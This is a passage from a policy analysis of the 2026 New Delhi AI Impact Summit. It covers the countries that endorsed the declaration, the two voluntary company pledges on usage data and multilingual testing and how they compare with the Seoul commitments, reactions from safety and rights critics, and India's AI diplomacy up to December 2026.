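Governments with opposite views on global AI governance could support the declaration because it takes no position on the question. On 20 February, the day Kratsios spoke against global governance, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as a sign of its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance".

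### How many countries endorsed it

Once the wording was settled, the organisers used the extra day to collect endorsements. "We are just trying to maximise the number," Vaishnaw told reporters on the Friday, according to *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*, an AFP report in The Daily Tribune. The declaration had more than 70 endorsements by then, and he hoped to pass 80.

Published totals range from 86 to 94, mostly because countries kept joining and because some writers counted international organisations and others did not:

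- On 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the text, as The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported. The organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. That makes 88.
- Bangladesh then joined, which gives the 89 on the list from the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Several early analyses use this figure.
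- Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by Tuesday 24 February, according to a ministry statement in Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).
- Colombia is on the latest list from India's Ministry of External Affairs, which has 90 countries and the two organisations, or 92 in all.

The figure of 94 comes from one of the Carnegie India essays, which gives 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, but the 92 already includes those two organisations.

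The list is much longer than the one for Paris and includes both governments that refused to sign there, the United States and the United Kingdom. Russia and Ukraine are on it, as are Iran and Israel. Several large countries of the Global South are missing, including South Africa, Nigeria, Argentina, Pakistan and Vietnam. A country may be absent because it objects or because its government did not get around to approving the declaration, and there is no public explanation for any of these five.

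### The two company pledges

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. They are two voluntary pledges, one on usage data and one on testing models across languages and cultures.

Under the usage pledge, companies will develop better measures of how AI is spreading through the economy and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. The findings should help governments judge AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. The language pledge covers datasets, benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and expertise for languages underrepresented in current tests. Companies can choose their own methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

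Thirteen companies signed, according to both CPPR and Singh and colleagues. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the American consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven of them, but it lists Anthropic twice, which may have displaced another name. The seven international companies it names are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the four Indian ones are Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. Some press lists got these names wrong, apparently because reporters misheard the minister. For example, Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* spells BharatGen as "Bharatjan".

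All seven international companies had also signed the Seoul Commitments. The other nine Seoul signatories, including xAI, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, are not on The Asia Group's list, though up to two of them could be among the names missing from it.

#### What usage data would look like

A company that wants to show how people in India use its chatbot at work could take a random sample of a million conversations, remove names and other identifying details, and have a model sort each conversation by task, such as fixing code, drafting a legal notice or planning a lesson. It could then match the tasks to occupations and publish the totals by state, leaving out any group so small that someone in it could be recognised. If software work fell from half the total one year to a third the next, AI would probably be spreading to other kinds of work.

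A labour ministry could use such figures to decide where to offer retraining, as Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission had hoped before the summit. But they would show only what people ask a chatbot to do, not whether the answers were good, whether anyone lost a job, or what happens to people who don't use AI.

#### What a multilingual evaluation would look like

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis. The disease is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a medical test for AI models written in English for Western users may hardly mention it. A good score on a Hindi translation of that test is therefore little evidence that a company's model can help an Indian patient with a persistent cough.

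A better test would start from the questions people in India ask. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project took this approach with Samiksha, a set of tests they developed with India's community health workers, who could tell them which terms people use and how long they like an answer to be. For tuberculosis, the testers would collect questions in patients' own words, including those shaped by the stigma of the disease, and agree with local clinicians on what a good answer must contain. They would then put the questions to the model and have Hindi speakers with medical knowledge mark the answers. Asking the same questions in English would show how much of the failure is due to language and how much to the model's medical knowledge.

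Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. They also want outsiders to run some of the tests and companies to publish the detailed results.

#### Compared with Seoul

The language pledge bears on safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language, and a wrong medical answer can hurt someone. DGA Group understood it to extend safety testing to other languages. The usage pledge is about economics, so Nolan's term for the two pledges, "safety commitments", is only partly right.

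Unlike the Seoul Commitments, neither pledge ties a test result to a decision. The companies in Seoul promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and to give "specific examples of situations where the models or systems would pose intolerable risk" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents). A company that signed in New Delhi could find that its model gives terrible medical advice in Tamil and still release it without breaking either pledge.

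The commitments companies made in Seoul and New Delhi are all voluntary, and the Seoul commitments still apply to the companies that signed them. The New Delhi commitments cover some new subjects but don't set any new limit.

### What existed by December 2026

IndiaAI has posted the Charter, the framework for the Trusted AI Commons, the guidance note, and the principles on skills and on resilience. These documents were easier to deliver than the platforms and networks, which need staff and money and have made less progress.

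**Global AI Impact Commons.** The Commons is a working website, opened at the summit, that lists AI projects with measurable benefits. Singh and colleagues explain that each entry uses a standard format to describe a project's results, its partners, and the money, technology and staff it needs, so that another government can judge whether to copy it. According to its entry, Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms, needs few resources and suits countries that share India's common-law tradition. Courts in Africa are now trying it. The site will need regular upkeep and steady funding, and its design favours success stories. Singh and colleagues suggest adding projects that failed, which might be more useful to an official about to spend public money.

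**Trusted AI Commons.** The framework for this shared library also covers auditing and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and contributors take part voluntarily. The library had not opened by late February, and there is no sign that it had opened by early December 2026. At the summit, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, invited submissions of open-source tools for the "upcoming" Commons, with a deadline of 31 March. Its partners in the call included Mozilla and Britain's AI Security Institute. The tools they select go into the OECD's catalogue, so some of the Commons' planned contents may already be available there.

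**Science network and social empowerment platform.** There is no sign that either is operating. The governments took note only of the platform's "development", so it may not have existed when they endorsed the declaration. The Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, from the same working group, has published a document.

**Company pledges.** No signatory appears to have published a report under either pledge, though the usage data is not due until the Geneva summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of how people use their chatbots in 2025, so the usage pledge is a bigger change for companies that had not. The Asia Group lists two announcements from the week of the summit that are relevant to the language pledge, both about work that must have begun before it. Anthropic was working on locally relevant tests with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat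 AI, and Cohere's research arm released open models that cover more than 70 languages.

The companies are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which grew out of a code of conduct for AI developers. According to Brookings, organisations send the OECD reports on how they govern AI and manage its risks, and the OECD publishes them. The framework was not designed for usage statistics or test scores in languages such as Tamil, so a company could file a complete report and omit most of what it promised in New Delhi.

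## How safety observers and others judged the summit, February to December 2026

Reactions depended largely on what people thought such summits were for. People who wanted governments to deal with the dangers of frontier AI were disappointed. Supporters of helping poorer countries benefit more from the technology were happier, though some of them thought India had failed by its own standard.

### Critics on safety grounds

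Mark Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were missing from the official outcome. He was right, but corridor conversations were never likely to change the outcome because officials had all but settled the declaration before the summit opened. Anyone who wanted the text to include loss of control had to persuade a government by early February.

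IAPS found the declaration that governments endorsed mild and largely aspirational, with much of its language taken from past UN resolutions. It contrasted this with statements by Altman and Hassabis that same week about superintelligence or AGI within a few years. IAPS also called the company pledges a retreat from the Seoul commitments and their risk thresholds.

Comparing New Delhi with Seoul makes the Seoul summit look slightly more successful than it was. IAPS itself conceded that several companies had yet to publish the safety frameworks they promised there, and that their record on transparency and outside testing was uneven. But the International AI Safety Report counted twelve companies that had such frameworks. New Delhi was therefore a retreat from a promise that companies had partly kept and had not been released from.

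The Seoul promise was specific enough for IAPS to check whether each company had kept it by publishing a framework. The New Delhi pledges will be harder to check, because companies choose their own methods and even a very thin report on usage might count as keeping the promise.

Two people from India's AI safety community, who organised the mixer on 17 February, were nearly as critical of their own side. At the main summit, they heard panellists speak vaguely on stage but much more frankly about risk in private, which fits Brakel's account. None of the sessions they attended covered the concentration of economic power or "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over work and decisions. They preferred AI Safety Connect, but found that many policymakers there could not name a study or test behind their claims about risk. They thought people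 at both events underestimated how fast models were improving.

The two described themselves as newcomers to policy and could attend only a few of several hundred sessions, so their account is better evidence of the discussion's tone than of what the whole programme left out.

### Russell's hopes and the American endorsement

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and prominent AI safety campaigner, was more forgiving. He called the commitments "not completely inconsequential", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), and thought the most important thing was that they existed. He wanted countries to build on them toward binding laws that would protect their people from unacceptable risks.

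There is some precedent for this. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo on how to organise the summits, notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the earlier meetings. Companies can use that code to show that they comply with EU law, so a voluntary promise at a summit can end up close to regulation. The difficulty for Russell is that a law based on the New Delhi pledges would make companies publish usage statistics and test their models in more languages, but would not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

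Observers disagreed more sharply about why the United States endorsed the declaration after refusing to do so in Paris, and what that meant. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute took the endorsement as proof that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and would not protect the public.

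Both readings rely heavily on a non-binding endorsement by the United States. The bilateral declaration on AI that it signed with India on 20 February is a better guide to its views. In it, the two governments promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", which supports Kak's description of the agenda. Brookings' reading was also partly right, since the United States later sponsored more non-binding agreements that year, but in a group that it leads.

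Brookings also disputed that safety had disappeared, noting that it still came up in discussions of testing and standards, including work on a second version of the Hiroshima reporting framework. Several groups at the summit discussed how to test models that already score near the top of existing benchmarks. Brookings thought it more practical to start with the reliability of known capabilities than with unknown ones. That is sensible advice for a hospital buying a chatbot, but it doesn't address the concern of the governments at Bletchley about what the next models might be able to do.

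### Defenders of the wider agenda

The summit's tagline was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, told Perrigo that no credible AI summit in the West would have used it. She liked that difference, because the tagline made happiness, welfare and flourishing credible subjects for a discussion of AI.

Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, complained that "correct words" were serving "an insidious narrative of inevitability". Choudhary was still waiting to hear about lost jobs, power supplies and the effect on artists. This is a serious objection to an agenda based on welfare. India has a huge software workforce, and the executives on stage were promoting tools that write software. One of the seven working groups dealt with retraining, but there was much less talk of how many people might need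 it.

Konstantinos Komaitis also defended the focus on health, farming and education, in *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), published by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research group. He called it "a useful corrective" to a debate about existential risk and corporate competition. He regretted the lack of enforceable safety standards but pointed out that earlier summits were not designed to produce them either. Their results were practical, such as Britain's AI safety institute. This answers critics who expected binding rules from New Delhi, but not Brakel's complaint that the outcome left out the risks altogether. The governments at Bletchley had at least described the risks, which did not require binding rules.

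Advocates of multilingual testing could point to a more concrete gain, since the companies had promised nothing of the kind in Seoul. They also had an argument for people who care mainly about frontier AI. One group at a summit workshop on multilingual models discussed why a company might test rare languages out of self-interest. Testing a model in a language that hardly appears in its training data shows whether it can cope with unfamiliar material, which a company trying to build AGI needs to know.

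A safety critic can accept all of this and still want the thresholds. Testing a model in Tamil doesn't make it harder to test the same model for help with biological weapons, and the two subjects compete mainly for ministers' time.

### Rights groups and civil society

Another group of critics accepted inclusion as the goal and argued that India had not delivered it. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), a second Brookings article, contrasts the 600,000 recorded participants with the 100 at Bletchley. This was the first summit open to people without an invitation, but civil society groups were absent from the main discussions on the day the technology executives came. The only all-women panel was scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. One of its speakers, the former White House science official Alondra Nelson, observed that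 the summit clashed with both Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan.

Writing for Tech Policy Press during the summit, Sinha (2026) objected in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* to what India meant by "democratising" AI. In Sinha's view, it meant more data and computing power for domestic companies, combined with American-style deregulation, with little attention to privacy, discrimination or the distribution of profits. Sinha had wanted India to bring the middle powers together to pool resources and share markets, but thought it had courted American investors instead. Sinha saw possible value in the usage data that the companies had promised.

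Amnesty International was the harshest critic, because it objected to India's own use of AI. In Amnesty's *Global/India*, Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director, said world leaders had praised India's technology while its effects on human rights were "papered over". Amnesty had earlier investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad and documented an automated system in the state of Telangana that denied thousands of people support with food, income and housing.

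Brookings, by contrast, praised India's strategy of building AI services on its public digital systems as pragmatic and effective. Both judgements can be true, because a payment network may work well for hundreds of millions of people while a welfare system in the same country wrongly excludes some of them.

These complaints differ from the safety critics' in both subject and remedy. Brakel and IAPS wanted the summits to return to the most capable models and the few companies that build them. Amnesty was concerned with systems already in use, many of them run by governments. A return to Bletchley's focus would do little to satisfy Amnesty, which regarded the whole series as "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at protecting rights. Limits on frontier models would not help a family that has lost its food support because of a much simpler program. Russell and Amnesty both wanted binding law,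 but they would have put different things in it.

Free admission was the summit organisers' best answer to the charge of exclusion. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, described it as a deliberate attempt to democratise the summit, and the organisers of the safety mixer praised it too, despite their complaints. Thousands of young engineers heard people they would not otherwise have met, but attending gave them no say over the agenda or the declaration.

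### Leverage and the two-track proposal

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offered an explanation that has little to do with India. Leicht told Perrigo that frontier AI comes almost entirely from the United States, with a little from China, so other governments have no leverage to force a worldwide discussion. Leicht thinks most of them are not really needed for a decision. According to Nolan, the United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

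Schoof, the Dutch prime minister, argued in Delhi that middle powers have leverage through the supply chain. He had a point, since even the United States has sought allies to secure its supply of chips. But as far as the public record shows, those allies have used their position to get a place in the supply chain, and none has made its cooperation depend on how American companies test their models.

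If only a few countries can decide anything about frontier AI, one solution is to give them their own meeting. Velasco and colleagues had proposed this before the Paris summit, so their memo is not a response to New Delhi, though it reads rather like one. They warned that political attention could drift, and that future hosts might know less about frontier safety than the first ones did. Their plan would divide each summit in two:

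- **Track 1** would deal with the governance of advanced AI, including risks that cross borders. Its members would be countries that meet set criteria, such as having leading AI companies or expert talent, and the companies themselves would take part, perhaps as observers.
- **Track 2** would deal with AI's wider effects and its uses in the public interest. Many more countries would attend, and the host would set the agenda.

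The previous, current and next hosts would plan together over several years, with a small permanent staff and technical meetings between summits. The memo's practical reason for keeping advanced AI at the centre is that no other forum is dedicated to it. The memo also considers a summit on safety alone, but warns that people might find this too negative.

Under such a plan, India could have had its seven chakras without displacing anything. But only Track 1 members could vote on hosts or bid to host, so most of the Global South would permanently be in the less powerful half of the summit. Iliadis and Adams had already criticised the safety field for leaving these countries out. The memo has more than two dozen authors, including Bengio, Miailhe and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and not all of them necessarily agree with every recommendation.

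Leicht's argument is also a problem for the plan. A small track would bring together the governments that have leverage but would not give them a reason to use it. Kratsios's speech in Delhi suggests that the United States would be the hardest to persuade.

### India's AI diplomacy after the summit

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries. Komaitis had found it striking that the New Delhi Declaration mentions neither this meeting nor the UN's new scientific panel. India now spoke much more warmly of the UN. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, called it the world's foremost platform for reaching consensus and said the Dialogue had to take place there, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He added that Global South countries could not participate meaningfully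 in governing AI until they closed their capacity gaps.

The minister also said that responsible governance rests on human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse, and that the summit had reflected these principles. The declaration text from India's Ministry of External Affairs barely supports this. It doesn't mention human rights or describe any misuse. On security, the governments recognised industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation", which fall well short of a principle of human oversight. Prime Minister Modi did call for strong oversight and human direction in his speeches that week. Because the minister credited the summit and not the declaration, the claim is defensible if it refers to those speeches, but misleading if listeners took it to mean that some 90 governments had agreed.

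In September India hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. IAPS had suggested that India could use this meeting to turn the AI summit's momentum into organised cooperation among developing countries. On 12 September the leaders adopted a joint text that, like the AI summit's February text, is called the New Delhi Declaration. They recognised that AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). The tone is much like that of the February text. South Africa, a BRICS member, is not on the list of countries that endorsed the February declaration.

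India made its most specific commitments through Pax Silica, the chip alliance it joined during the summit. Nolan saw the decision to join as a sign of warmer relations after a quarrel over India's purchases of Russian oil. The alliance then grew quickly. In June, 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written for the think tank ORF America, Bean counts 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean defends the alliance but lists the usual criticisms: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

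On 15 November India, the United States and eight others signed the San Francisco Declaration. The other signatories were Australia, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying two kinds of assets to protect. One is sensitive technology that a hostile state might steal or buy. The other is infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. The text also proposes five working groups, on subjects that include supply chains, the adoption of AI and its "security and resilience". (It uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

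This declaration is more definite about danger than the one India negotiated in February, but it addresses different dangers, namely theft, sabotage and economic pressure that threaten the AI supply chain. Little of what the signatories agreed concerns harm from the models themselves, though the group on security and resilience might take that up.

India's idea of sovereignty is also flexible. In September India joined China and Russia in calling for a fairer and more representative international system. Two months later it signed the San Francisco Declaration with other members of an alliance meant to counter China's AI efforts. It was the only one of the ten signatories that is not a high-income country. India may see no contradiction, since it needs chips from the alliance and political support from the other group. But the coalition of middle powers that Sinha had hoped for, independent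 of both Washington and Beijing, had not appeared.

### The next summits

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The word "safe" is back, but it refers to the use of AI and not explicitly to the development of frontier models. The office also describes the summit series as dedicated to AI governance, a word the governments left out of the New Delhi Declaration.

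Some of the Swiss plans address the rights critics' complaints. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, announced the dates at the UN meeting in July, where he also spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 governments. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he wanted AI firmly anchored in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation. He also named developing countries' participation as a priority for 2027. The Road to Geneva, a series of preparatory events, will be open to civil society.

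The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of the preparations. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results. Alanoca and Okolo had raised the more basic problem that Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities and many participants will need visas. They asked for real financial help for those who need it most.

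The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, and the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said in Delhi that the two countries would work together, Swissinfo reported. That is a small step towards the joint planning that Velasco and colleagues recommended. The Swiss announcements of August 2026 do not mention a separate track for advanced AI. Some of the technical work is going to Singapore, which is to host a scientific exchange to update a shared list of AI safety research priorities.
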